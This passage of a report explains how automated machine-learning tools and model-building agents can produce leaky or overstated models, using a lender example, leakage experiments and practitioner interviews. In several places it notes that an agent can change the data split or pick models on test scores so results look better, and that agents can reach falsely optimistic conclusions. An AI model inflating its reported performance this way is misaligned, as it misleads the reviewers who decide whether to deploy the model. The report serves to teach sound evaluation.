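# Human Oversight of Automatically Generated Machine Learning Models: What Practitioners Check and What They Miss

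## What automated model building does and what people are asked to check

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that builds a predictive model from a dataset with little human work. A machine learning model is a rule whose numbers come from past examples. For instance, an algorithm can use records of loans that borrowers repaid or failed to repay to derive a rule that estimates the probability that a new applicant will default. A data scientist who builds such a rule by hand chooses how to clean the data, which inputs to construct, which type of model to use and how to tune it. AutoML software tries many combinations of these choices and returns the one with the best score. A model-building agent, a newer kind of tool, uses a language model to write, run and revise machine learning code by itself.

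With either tool, a person usually still decides whether the result is fit to use. In this report, a practitioner is anyone who builds, reviews or approves a model at work, from a trained data scientist to a credit manager who has never written code. Human oversight means the checks practitioners do before they put a model to use, and sometimes afterwards. They look for data that the model would not have in real use, evaluations that overstate its performance, and unfair treatment of some group of people. Much of the research on how well they do this concerns models built by hand, and it is an open question how far the findings apply to generated ones.

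### From upload to results screen

A hypothetical lender has a table of 20,000 past loans, one per row. The columns give the applicant's income and years in their current job, the loan's amount and purpose, the application date, the number of reminder letters the lender sent, and whether the borrower defaulted within two years (8% did). A credit analyst uploads the table to an AutoML tool, marks the column recording defaults as the target (the value to predict), and starts the run.

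The software first sets aside 4,000 loans as a test set, which it uses only once, after training and selection, to estimate performance on new cases. It divides the other 16,000 into training data, from which an algorithm fits a model, and a validation set, on which the software compares fitted models and chooses among them. Many tools rotate these roles to get more out of the same data, a procedure called cross-validation. Here the software splits the 16,000 loans into five parts, or folds, of 3,200 each. It trains on four folds, scores the model on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used once for validation.

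Keeping training, validation and test data separate matters because a model can fit its training rows closely by memorising random quirks in them. The selected model's validation score is also somewhat too high, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. Only the test set gives a fair estimate of performance, provided nobody uses it to choose a model.

Next, the software cleans the data, filling in missing incomes with the median and converting the text in the "purpose" column to numbers. Then it constructs new inputs, called features, such as the loan amount divided by income. These steps are part of the pipeline, the whole chain from raw data to prediction, and the software can vary them along with the model. One pipeline might fill gaps with the median and fit a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability). Another might drop incomplete rows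 and fit several hundred small decision trees. Each pipeline the search tries and scores is called a candidate. With 400 candidates and five folds, the software fits 2,000 models, which may take about an hour on a table of this size.

At the end, the analyst sees a results screen, which typically shows a ranking of the candidate models by score, charts of the winner's errors and most important inputs, and a button that puts the model into service. Suppose the winner has an AUC of 0.97. AUC, a common measure of ranking quality, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so 0.97 looks excellent. The inputs chart shows the number of reminder letters as the most important input.

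The lender sends reminder letters only after a borrower has missed a payment. No new applicant has received any, so in real use the column would be zero for everybody, and the model would rate almost every applicant as safe. This is data leakage, in which training or selection uses information that the model would not have in real use, and this raises its score. The test set does not reveal the problem because it contains the same column.

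Leakage can also be harder to notice. If the software computes the median income from all 20,000 loans before splitting them into training and test sets, a little information about the test rows enters the training data, though the effect is usually small. The effect can be large when a borrower has one loan in the training data and another in the test set, because the model can partly identify the borrower. Neither problem shows up on the results screen.

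### What the search optimises

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, gave the search a formal statement, the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone or something must fix before training starts, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. The problem is to find

$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

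Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available algorithms and $A^{(j)}$ is one of them. $\Lambda^{(j)}$ contains all the settings that this algorithm accepts, and $\lambda$ is one combination of those settings. There are $k$ folds, five in the loan example. For fold $i$, $D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$ is the data for fitting and $D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$ is the data for scoring. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the fitted model does on the validation data; in *Auto-WEKA* it is the share of cases the model misclassifies. The sum and the fraction $1/k$ average that loss over the folds. "Argmin" means choosing the algorithm and settings with the lowest average validation loss, and the stars mark that choice.

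If boosted trees of a certain depth misclassify 7.4%, 7.9%, 7.1%, 7.6% and 7.5% of the loans in the five folds, their average loss is 7.5%. A logistic regression with an average loss of 7.8% ranks below them.

No search can try every combination of algorithm and settings. The search space of Thornton and colleagues held 39 classification algorithms from WEKA, an open-source machine learning package, along with 3 methods of searching for useful inputs and 8 methods of evaluating them. They treated the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter so that a single search could cover everything. A second model, which takes less compute to run, guides the search by predicting a candidate's loss from its settings. The software uses these predictions to pick a promising candidate, trains and scores it, updates the second model with the result, and repeats until the time runs out. It then returns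 the candidate with the lowest loss. One of the two search methods they used can drop a poor candidate after a single cross-validation fold, and it picks every other candidate at random in case the second model is misleading.

The aim was to help users who are not experts, which is sensible for the part of the work that the formula describes. But the search responds only to what is in the formula, which has no term for the date on which a column became known or for the cost of turning away a good customer. A column that leaks the answer lowers the validation loss, so the search moves towards candidates that exploit it, and more computing time, if anything, makes this worse.

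### The decisions that stay with people

Someone has to choose the target, and "default within two years" would give a different model from "three missed payments in a row." The lender also knows outcomes only for loans it granted. The table has no rows for rejected applicants, although the model will have to score people like them.

Choosing the data requires knowing how the lender works. A clerk in the collections department could say when reminder letters go out, but the software has only a column of numbers and a heading. Some tools help by flagging columns that predict the target suspiciously well, but a statistical test can't always distinguish a leak from a strong legitimate predictor.

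People also need to check how the software splits the loans into training and test sets. If it splits them at random, the model trains on some loans from 2025 and is tested on others from the same months. But the lender wants to predict next year's loans, under next year's interest rates. Splitting by date, with the latest loans in the test set, imitates that situation better and often gives a lower score. If some borrowers have several loans, all of one person's loans also need to be in the same set.

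The software can choose a poor model if the metric it uses to rank candidates is unsuitable. If 8% of borrowers default, a rule that marks every applicant as safe is right 92% of the time. The boosted trees above, with a loss of 7.5%, beat that rule by half a percentage point. AUC avoids this problem, but it weights all ranking errors equally, whereas a lender may lose far more from one bad loan than from one refused customer. AUC also doesn't compare error rates between groups, such as men and women, which requires separate fairness measures.

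The last decision is whether to approve the model for use. In practice, the earlier decisions have often been made by the time the approver sees the model. An AutoML tool has a default data split and a default metric, and an analyst who accepts both has made two consequential choices, perhaps without realizing it.

### What explanation tools show

An explanation tool is software that shows which inputs drove a model's predictions. The best known is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. It is named after Shapley values, a method in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose the model's average predicted risk is 8% and one applicant gets 21%. SHAP might attribute 9 of the 13 extra percentage points to the size of the loan relative to income and 6 to a short time in the current job, and subtract 2 for the purpose of the loan. It calculates each input's contribution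 by averaging how much the prediction changes when that input becomes known, across the different orders in which the inputs could be revealed. For models of this kind, the software often adds up the contributions in log-odds, a different scale for probabilities. A summary plot collects the contributions for many applicants and shows which inputs matter most overall and in which direction.

A generalised additive model takes another route. It is itself a predictive model, with a form simple enough for a person to read:

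$$g(p) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_m(x_m)$$

The predicted probability of default is $p$, and $g$ converts it to log-odds. The constant $\beta_0$ is a starting value, each $x$ is an input, and each $f$ is a curve that the algorithm fits to the data. Because the model adds the curves together, the reader can look at one at a time and see, for example, how the predicted risk changes with income when the other inputs stay the same. But the basic form leaves out interactions, such as a large loan being risky only for people with unstable jobs, unless the builder adds terms for them.

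Both displays show how the model behaves, but the reader has to judge whether that behaviour makes sense. A SHAP plot of the lender's model would put reminder letters at the top, and an analyst who knows the collections process might question that immediately. Another analyst might find it natural that people who get reminders default, and take the plot as confirmation. An income curve might show a puzzling dip in risk at exactly zero, because the lender entered zero for long-standing customers whose income it never asked about. Any reader could see the dip, but would need some knowledge of the records to recognise it as an error.

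### How a model-building agent differs

An AutoML tool works within a space of options that its developers defined in advance, but an agent isn't limited to such a space. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's task as a search over possible Python scripts for the one with the highest score. The score is defined to cover the whole script, which divides the data into training and validation sets, trains the model, and computes the metric on the validation data.

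In the formula for AutoML, the algorithm and settings vary while the folds and the loss stay fixed. An agent that writes the whole script can also change the folds and how the loss is computed. Suppose an agent working on the loan data replaces a split by date with a random split, and the AUC rises from 0.74 to 0.79. A reviewer who sees only the two scores cannot tell whether the model improved or the test became easier, and would have to read the code to find out.

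Automated model building can also change how data is handled. Nam and colleagues observed that scripts written by language models sometimes filled in missing values using statistics from the test data, the same leak as in the median income example above. They added a checker, also based on a language model, that examines the data preparation code before the script runs and rewrites it if it detects leakage, so no person carries out this check.

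By late 2026, agents need less supporting software than before. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave a language model one long session with access to files and a command line, and let it work for up to 24 hours at a time on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts model-building contests. With GLM 5.2, the agent reached medal standard in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the more elaborate systems they tested with the same model. The agent typically built one general pipeline and spent the rest of the session trying variations of it, a kind of hyperparameter search "over code patches rather than parameter values".

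Their comparison also shows why a stable split matters. The agent never saw the hidden test scores, so the final submission had to be chosen using its own validation scores. In the single long session, the chosen submission ranked 1.9 percentile points below the best one the agent had made. When the same 24 hours were divided among separate attempts that each started from scratch, the gap was 6.8 points. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the long session did better presumably because the agent reused one validation procedure throughout.

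An agent's medals in public competitions are imperfect evidence of its skill, because it might find the winning solutions online. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of leakage, which inflates the agent's apparent skill, from leakage inside a pipeline the agent builds, which inflates the score of one model. A practitioner deciding whether to approve a model has to worry mainly about the second kind.

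Agents make review easier in one respect, because they leave code and often a trace log, which records what the agent tried, ran and discarded. *Demonstration of BobFlow* (Bai, Huang and Li, 2026) points out that a chat window gives analysts little view of the intermediate steps, while scripts and notebooks give them more but require them to follow the details of the code. Agents of this type can also run thousands of pipelines in a single search, according to *stratum* (Phani, Strauss and Schelter, 2026). A complete log of such a search is available to reviewers but too long to inspect in practice.

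Companies already sell such agents for everyday data work. Databricks' *Genie Code* documentation describes an agent that plans a solution, runs code, uses the output to improve its results and fixes errors automatically. In a sample prompt from Microsoft, the user takes two sentences to ask for a model that predicts which customers will leave and to name the metrics. By default, a separate AI classifier approves the agent's actions, though users can choose to approve each one themselves. In Microsoft's undated help page for the same product, the agent instead asks before it runs code, and the user can answer "Always allow". Either way, the approval covers whether an action may go ahead, not whether the data are split correctly or a column leaks information about the outcome. Databricks leaves that judgement to the user, who is to "stay in the loop and decide what to keep".

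The most detailed figures on use come from an AI laboratory, where the work is AI research and engineering rather than credit scoring. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one intervention. People there still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The credit analyst keeps much the same decisions, which depend on somebody noticing when a result is wrong. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues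 warn in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* that agents can reach falsely optimistic conclusions that users find difficult to detect.

### Trust, willingness to deploy and fault detection

Studies of oversight measure at least three different things, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another. Stated trust is a person's answer to a question, such as a rating from 1 to 7 for "I trust this model". Willingness to deploy is a real or hypothetical choice to put the model to use. Fault detection means finding a fault that the model actually has.

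If 50 analysts saw the results screen of the lender's leaky model, with its AUC of 0.97, and another 50 saw the screen of a model built without the reminder letters, with an AUC of 0.76, the first group would probably report more trust. That would be reasonable given what is on the screen, but the leaky model deserves less trust. A trust rating reflects the score, the look of the charts, the vendor's reputation and the rater's temperament. It can reflect the model's soundness only if the rater can tell whether the model is sound, and that ability is what is in question. For the same reason, a study in which an explanation tool raises trust has not yet shown a benefit, since more trust is useful when the model is sound but would lose the lender money when the model is leaky.

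Willingness to deploy is closer to what happens at work, but it has the same weakness. It also has a second one, because an analyst can refuse a faulty model without having noticed what is wrong with it. She may turn down the leaky model because she dislikes automation, fears the regulator, or wants a second opinion first. Someone who refuses every model will reject all the faulty ones without finding a single fault. If 30% of analysts reject the leaky model and 30% reject the sound one, the rejections are no evidence that anyone noticed the leak.

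Trust and willingness still matter. They influence whether an organisation uses a model at all, and distrust may well lead a person to look harder. Researchers can find out whether it does, and whether looking harder reveals any faults, only by measuring detection. For that they need a model with a known fault, usually a planted error, which is a fault they put into the data or the model on purpose. They also need a sound model for comparison, because some people report faults everywhere. Finally, they need a record of what each participant pointed to, because whoever has to repair the pipeline can act on "this column comes from after the loan" more easily than on "something seems off". Even a careful experiment of this kind measures detection only for the faults that the researchers thought to plant.

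## Theory: why a faulty model can get a good score

People use a test score to predict how well a model will do on new cases. The prediction is sound only if the test rows were not used to train or choose the model, and if they have the same columns that will be available when the model is in use. When one of these conditions fails, the software still calculates the score correctly and reports no error.

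### Types of leakage and how much they add

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted leakage into eight types after surveying 17 research fields in which reviewers had found it. Four types come from poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, choosing the inputs using both sets, and having the same rows in both. The fifth is giving the model an input it should not have. In the other three, the test set differs from the cases the model is meant for because it was chosen without regard to time, its rows are not independent of the training rows, or it leaves out some kinds of case. They studied published science, but their definitions apply equally to a pipeline written by software.

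They concede that earlier work did not count unrepresentative test cases as leakage. Testing on such cases isn't leakage under a strict definition, which requires forbidden information to reach the model, but they include it because it overstates performance in the same way.

The classification does not show which types of leakage matter most, but two experiments from 2026 measured this by deliberately adding leaks to pipelines and comparing the scores with those of clean versions. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047 public datasets with a median of 1,901 rows and 18 columns. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) used eight small datasets, two of them synthetic, and three kinds of model. The researchers wrote the pipelines without AutoML or agents. They measured how leaks change scores and did not test whether anyone could find the leaks. The effects below are in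 points of AUC, where one point is 0.01.

### Duplicate rows

Suppose the lender's data export ran twice for some branches, so that a share $d$ of the test rows also sits in the training data. A model that has memorised those rows gets them all right. On the remaining share, $1-d$, it performs at its true accuracy, $a$. The score is therefore

$$\text{score} = d + (1-d)\,a$$

With a true accuracy of 75% and $d = 0.2$, the measured accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%. The five extra percentage points come from duplicates that the model would otherwise have got wrong.

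The formula assumes perfect memorisation, but most models memorise far less. When Sharma copied 20% of the test rows into the training data, AUC rose by only 1.5 points on average. It rose by 2.6 points for random forests, which average many decision trees, and by 0.7 for logistic regression. A tree can isolate a single row and store its answer, whereas a logistic regression has one weight per input and can hardly adjust to one row among hundreds. The average is also low because several of the datasets were so easy that a model trained without the copied rows already scored near 1. On the two hardest datasets, AUC rose by 3.6 and 4.8 points. Roth found a similar pattern across six kinds of model, with the largest effect for decision trees of unlimited depth.

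In an automated search, this difference can change which model is selected as well as its score. If a logistic regression has a true AUC of 0.76 and a random forest 0.75, Sharma's average effects would raise them to about 0.767 and 0.776. If the duplicates also fall on both sides of the validation split, the search would then return the random forest, which is the worse model.

Real collections can contain far more duplicates than 20%. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, examined a benchmark of passwords and keys that programmers had left in public code. In 69% of its 97,479 samples, the surrounding code was identical to that of another sample. They trained several models on part of the benchmark, using an automatic search only to choose the settings. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a random forest scored 0.89 with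 the duplicates in place, 0.77 with one copy of each, and 0.65 when tested only on samples unlike any other. A large pretrained code model fell much less, from 0.97 to 0.90. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, since removing copies also shrank the training data, and the unusual samples may be harder.

### An input from after the event

Collection calls, like the reminder letters in the lender's table, begin only after a missed payment. Of the 4,000 loans in the test set, 320 ended in default. Suppose staff called 95% of the defaulters (304 people) and 5% of the borrowers who repaid (184 people). A model that predicts default only from whether a borrower was called would have an AUC of 0.95.

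Among the test borrowers without calls, 16 of 3,512 defaulted, so the model would predict a default risk of about 0.5% for every new applicant, when 8% of them will default. A model with other inputs may do somewhat better, but the search favored candidates that relied on the calls, so the leak may have damaged the model as well as its score by leaving income or loan size with little weight.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs for high blood pressure. They don't subdivide this type because whether an input is legitimate depends on the problem. The same column of call counts would be a legitimate input for a model that predicts which borrowers already in arrears will catch up, because that model makes its prediction later.

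### Choosing inputs before the split

Many pipelines drop most of their columns before training. If the software keeps the columns that correlate best with the outcome and computes those correlations on all the rows, the choice of inputs depends partly on the test rows.

The textbook demonstration, from Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, uses random data. A GitHub user, devmacrile, quotes the passage beside code for a rerun. The data has 50 cases, split evenly between two classes, and 5,000 columns of random numbers unrelated to the classes, so every possible model has a true error rate of 50%. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman first used all 50 cases to select the 100 columns that correlated most with the classes. They then used those columns to cross-validate a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the class of the most similar training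 case. The average error over 50 simulations was 3%.

With only 50 cases, the correlation between a random column and the classes typically strays about 0.14 from zero, and the best 100 of 5,000 columns stray at least twice as far. Those correlations are accidents of these particular cases. But the held-out cases took part in the selection, so the accidents hold for them too: in a random set of ten, the chosen columns still had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the classes. A hundred weak hints of that size add up to an almost perfect prediction. On new cases the correlations would average zero. (The rerun by devmacrile gave an error of 8.7%. The code trains on one fold and tests on the other four, the reverse of the usual arrangement, which may explain the difference.)

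Setting aside a test set doesn't help if its rows have already been used to build the model. In an example from *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022), a short script generates 200 rows and 10,000 random columns, keeps the best 25 columns, and only then splits off a test set. Boosted trees reach 76% accuracy on that test set, although their true accuracy is 50%.

Few business tables look like this. The danger grows with the number of columns relative to rows, because more columns will match the outcome by chance. Roth found a negligible effect on typical datasets, but an average effect of 1.8 points on the 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows. The risk is therefore large for a hospital with 200 patients and thousands of gene measurements, and small for a lender with 20,000 loans and half a dozen columns.

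Steps that ignore the outcome inflate the score even less. In Sharma's experiment, filling gaps with a median taken over all the rows, a standard textbook example of leakage, made almost no difference. Rescaling the columns had similarly little effect. In Roth's experiments, no step of this type added more than half a point. Both researchers mostly used random splits of independent rows, so these results may not apply to data that change over time.

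Target encoding, a common way to turn categories into numbers, uses the outcome. For example, it replaces each postcode with the default rate among loans from that postcode. If a postcode has two loans and one is in the test set, that loan's own outcome makes up half of the number the model receives. Sharma tested this with a random, meaningless category and a logistic regression. AUC rose by 5.9 points when each category had about two rows and by 0.6 points when each had fifty.

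An AutoML tool can avoid these faults by repeating every such step within each training fold, but it cannot repeat work that the analyst did before uploading the data. For example, if the analyst used a spreadsheet to add a column of default rates by postcode, the uploaded table already contains the leak.

### Test cases unlike the cases in use

Borrowers who come back for a second loan cause a weaker form of the duplicate problem. Suppose 30% of the test loans belong to people who have another loan in the training data. Because the model has already learned something about these people, it is right about 90% of them, compared with 75% of new borrowers. Its score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 79.5%. That is a fair forecast if 30% of future applicants will also be returning customers, but it is too high for a lender entering a new region, where the right figure is 75%. Kapoor and Narayanan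 make the same exception, and they mention a study of tissue images that had the same patients in its training and test data, although its claim was about new patients.

A random split can also inflate a model's score when conditions change over time. Suppose a factory closes in one town, and 400 of the 1,000 borrowers there default. A random split puts about 800 of their loans in the training data and 200 in the test set. The model learns that the town is risky, and the test results confirm it. If the lender instead splits by date and the closure affects only the latest loans, all 1,000 are in the test set, and the model gives them roughly the same 6% risk as everyone else. This result better reflects how the model will perform in use, because next year's closure will probably be in another town.

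Roth measured the difference on 14 datasets with real timestamps, where random splitting added an average of 2.3 points. The sample is small, and datasets whose patterns did not change over time showed almost no effect, so it is hard to predict how much a given lender would overstate its results.

Even when the data are split by date, a realistic test needs a two-year gap between the last training loan and the first test loan. The lender learns whether a loan has defaulted within two years only when those two years are over, so on any given day it can train only on loans at least that old. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) presents software that can enforce such gaps.

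A test set can also be too easy because somebody removed the difficult cases. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research on diagnosing autism that excluded borderline patients. If a third of real patients were borderline, a model that correctly diagnosed 90% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones would be 80% accurate, but it would score 90% on a test without the borderline cases. The absence of rejected applicants from the lender's data may have a similar effect, although nobody can calculate its size without knowing whether those applicants would have repaid.

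### The best of many scores

All the data can be clean and the winner's validation score still too high. Suppose 200 candidates each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the software scores them on 1,000 validation cases. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the truth, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126$$

or 1.26 points. Here $a$ is the true accuracy and $n$ is the number of validation cases. Some candidates score 79% and others 81% by luck alone, and the search returns the luckiest. If the candidates' luck is independent and follows the usual bell curve, the expected score of the best among $m$ is

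$$E[\text{best}] = a + \sigma\, e_m$$

where $e_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For $m = 200$ it is about 2.75. The probability that all 200 draws stay below some value $z$ is $\Phi(z)^{200}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that one draw does, and this reaches one half at $z = 2.70$, so a maximum in that region is ordinary. The winner should therefore score about 80 + 2.75 × 1.26, or 83.5%, although it is no better than the rest.

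The size of the validation set affects the best score more than the number of candidates does. With 1,000 validation cases, the best of 10 candidates would score about 81.9% and the best of 1,000 about 84.1%. With 100 cases, the best of 200 would score about 91%.

Real candidates are not independent. The software scores them on the same cases, and many differ only in one setting, so they tend to be right and wrong about the same loans. Suppose the correlation between any two candidates' scores is $\rho$. Each candidate's luck then consists of a part that all of them share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together and gives no candidate an advantage, so only the private part feeds the maximum:

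$$E[\text{best}] = a + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; e_m$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the overstatement shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.1. Roth's *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* describes an example from 2006, in which Varma and Simon tuned models on 40 cases with random labels. The true error was therefore 50%, but the selected models' cross-validated errors averaged between 37.8% and 41.7%. According to Roth, the bias was no larger because neighbouring settings are similar.

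Random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers for the random steps in training, provide a cleaner test of the theory. Random forests that differ only in their seed are equally good on average, so any gain from picking the best is luck. In Roth's data, the gain was 1.2 points for the best of 5 seeds and 2.6 for the best of 100. The ratio between these gains is almost exactly the ratio between the formula's values, $e_5 = 1.16$ and $e_{100} = 2.51$.

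When candidates differ in quality, selection also tends to pick a better model, and this improvement is hard to separate from luck. Roth found that choosing the best of 10 configurations by their test scores added 4 points compared with picking one at random. Part of that gain comes from a better model. When the data contain no signal, any gain from selection is luck. Simulations in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) show a bias that tends to be largest in this case.

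Statisticians call this overstatement selection bias, though Kapoor and Narayanan use that term for an unrepresentative test set. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that it occurs even when software tunes only two settings. They compared tuning the settings once on all the data, before cross-validation, with tuning them afresh within each fold. The first procedure gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. These differences are small, but often as large as those between competing algorithms.

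They also found that a long search can return a worse model. On synthetic data with 64 training cases, the cross-validation error kept falling as the search continued, but the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 steps. On a heart dataset with 170 training cases, a version of the model with a separate setting for every input scored better on the criterion that guided the search, but misclassified 22.8% of the test cases, against 16.7% for the simpler version. AutoML tools may tune dozens of settings, which should increase this risk, at least on small datasets.

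### An untouched test set and nested cross-validation

The simplest remedy is to score the chosen model on a separate test set. On 1,000 cases that were not used to choose it, the model's expected score is its true accuracy of 80%, because its luck on the validation cases does not carry over. The standard error is still 1.26 points, so a score of 78% or 82% would not be unusual, but the score is now as likely to be too low as too high.

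A test set gives a fair estimate only once. If the analyst compares the 20 best candidates on the test set and picks the highest scorer, the test set has become a second validation set. If the candidates were independent and equally good, this would inflate the reported score by about 2.4 points. A model-building agent that can read its test scores can select models the same way.

Small datasets may not have enough rows for a separate test set, but nested cross-validation can use every row for both selection and testing. In the loan example, the software would divide the data into five outer folds and set one aside. It would run the entire search on the other four, including the cross-validation that ranks the candidates, and then score the winner on the fold it had set aside. It would repeat this for each outer fold and average the five scores. This way, no model is scored on rows that were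 used to choose it. Cawley and Talbot argue that selection is part of fitting, and that anything the software does to choose a model must be repeated in every fold.

The result describes the search procedure rather than one model, since each outer fold may select a different model. Nesting the lender's search in five outer folds also raises the number of fitted models from 2,000 to 10,000. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, considered nesting impractical where cross-validation already takes a lot of computation, and proposed estimating the bias from the results of the ordinary folds. In their example, the corrected error averaged 7.3%, close to the true test error of 7.8%. Nesting also leaves some bias, up to 4 points in Varma and Simon's experiment.

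Neither remedy helps with the other faults. Collection calls are in every fold, and random outer folds split duplicates, repeat borrowers and neighbouring months between folds, just as random inner folds do.

### What could reveal each fault

The table below shows which of six kinds of evidence can reveal each fault. "Data provenance" is the record of where the rows and columns came from and when somebody filled them in. The search log lists the candidate models and their scores. Fresh data are cases from after the model was finished, or from another place. "No" means that a fault of ordinary size leaves no recognisable sign in that kind of evidence.

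| Fault | Score | Explanation plot | Code | Data provenance | Search log | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from after the event | If implausibly high | If the reader knows when the column gets its values | No | Yes | If one column makes scores jump | Yes |
| Duplicate rows | No | No | If the code creates them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same person in training and test data | No | If an identifier ranks high | With knowledge of the data | Yes | No | Yes, with new people |
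| Inputs chosen before the split | If implausibly high | No | Yes | If it happened before the upload | No | Yes |
| Random split where time matters | No | No | With knowledge of the data | Yes | If a split by date also ran | Yes, with later cases |
| Best validation score reported as performance | If a test score stands beside it | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test set used to choose the model | No | No | If the choice is in the code | No | If complete | Yes |
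| Some kinds of case missing | No | No | If the code removed them | Yes | No | If it includes them |

An ordinary results screen shows the score and the explanation plot. Several rows of the table have "no" under both, and an analyst cannot find those faults by studying the screen more carefully. For example, suppose one lender has a clean test set and a model that is correct for 80% of new applicants. A second lender's model is correct for only 75%, but it has memorised the fifth of its test rows that duplicate training rows. Both screens show 80%. The charts of important inputs can also match, because duplicates affect which rows the model has seen, not which columns it uses. The second lender's analyst would then see no sign of the fault. A count of identical rows would reveal it in seconds, but either she or the tool would have to run that count on the data.

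Some faults show on the screen. An AUC of 0.97 for loan defaults should alarm anyone who knows that sound models in the industry score around 0.75. A bar for collection calls at the top of the feature importance chart shows the source of the leak. Reviewers should look for these signs, but they appear only when the leak is strong, and recognizing them requires knowing what is normal. A weaker leak that raises the score from 75% to 80% looks like a real improvement.

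Even a near-perfect score does not always cause alarm. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the preprint of their survey, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) describe a civil war prediction study published in a leading political science journal. It reached near-perfect accuracy because some of its inputs were stand-ins for civil war itself. But rejecting every AUC above 0.97 would have thrown out sound models, since clean models had an average AUC above 0.98 on four of Sharma's eight datasets.

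Reviewers can find more faults by reading the code, but not all of them. Yang and colleagues built a program that checks code for overlapping rows, repeated use of a test set, and preprocessing before the split. They left out leaky inputs and wrong splits because finding those requires a deep understanding of the data. For example, code that loads a column of collection calls looks like code that loads any other column, so a reviewer can't tell from that line alone that the input is leaky.

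Testing a model on fresh data reveals almost every fault, but the data have to record what the lender knew on the day of each application. If the analyst uses last year's loans with the call counts already filled in, the test data contain the same leak and the score stays high. Kapoor and Narayanan note the common recommendation to deploy commercial models on a small scale first, which avoids that mistake. For a model that predicts default within two years, full results take two years.

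## Interviews: what users of automated tools say they check

Most direct evidence on whether people look beyond the results screen comes from interviews. In three studies published between 2021 and 2023, people talked about AutoML at work, and in more recent ones, people described how they check code that AI writes for them.

Many teams automate only part of the work. *AutoML Adoption in ML Software* (van der Blom, Serban and colleagues, 2021) reports that 8% of 307 respondents said their teams automated the choice of model and settings "completely", 26% "mostly", 35% "partially" and 31% "not at all". Teams with more than two years of experience automated more than newer ones, which is a little surprising for software meant to help beginners. A practitioner at a technology company reported worrying more about overfitting (a model memorising quirks of its data) with AutoML than with manual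 work, and reviewing the inputs the software had selected to see whether they made sense.

A later poster, *AutoML Adoption* by van der Blom, Serban and colleagues, summarises 15 interviews with people in industry and research. The risks interviewees named included software that overfits or exploits problems in the data, and people who miss details because they handle the data less. These worries are sensible, but people who know about a risk may still not check for it.

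### Checking results by hand

Between May and July 2022, Sun, Song and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used AutoML at work (*AutoML in The Wild*, 2023). The participants had 2 to 16 years of experience with machine learning, and their jobs ranged from marketing manager at a small agency to head of technology at a healthcare organisation.

According to a table in the study, three of the 19 interviewees validated the software's results by hand, two tracked the search, and six made their own charts. Two people described two of these practices, so ten described none. At least three of the six who made charts had clients in mind, and a chart for a client is more a means of persuasion than a check. Excluding the charts, five people described a way of checking the model or the search.

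One of them, a data scientist in healthcare, had used a tool that reported only precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Precision alone can mislead, because a model that flags 10 of the lender's 320 defaulters and nobody else has perfect precision, although it misses the other 310. Adding metrics would expose that weakness but not the leak from the reminder letters, which improves every metric that the software calculates on the same test set.

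A software engineer in finance said her company compares the AutoML model's credit scores with those from an earlier, trusted model and suspects a problem if they differ greatly. This would probably reveal the leak from the reminder letters, unless the earlier model had also used them and so gave similar scores. The check also can't distinguish an error from a real improvement, since both change the scores.

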